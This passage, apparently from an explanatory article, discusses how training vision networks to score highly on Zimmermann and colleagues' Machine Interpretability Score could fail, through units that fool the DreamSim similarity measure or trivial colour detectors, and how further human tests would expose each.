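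Zimmermann and colleagues hope that researchers will eventually train networks to have a high Machine Interpretability Score. This could go wrong in two ways. The network might learn units whose images DreamSim rates as similar but people do not. Repeating the matching task with new participants would expose this problem. Or the network might learn mostly simple colour detectors, which people can match but which explain little of what it does. The matching task would then confirm the high score, and the problem would appear only if people had to use the explanations for something else, such as predicting the network's mistakes.
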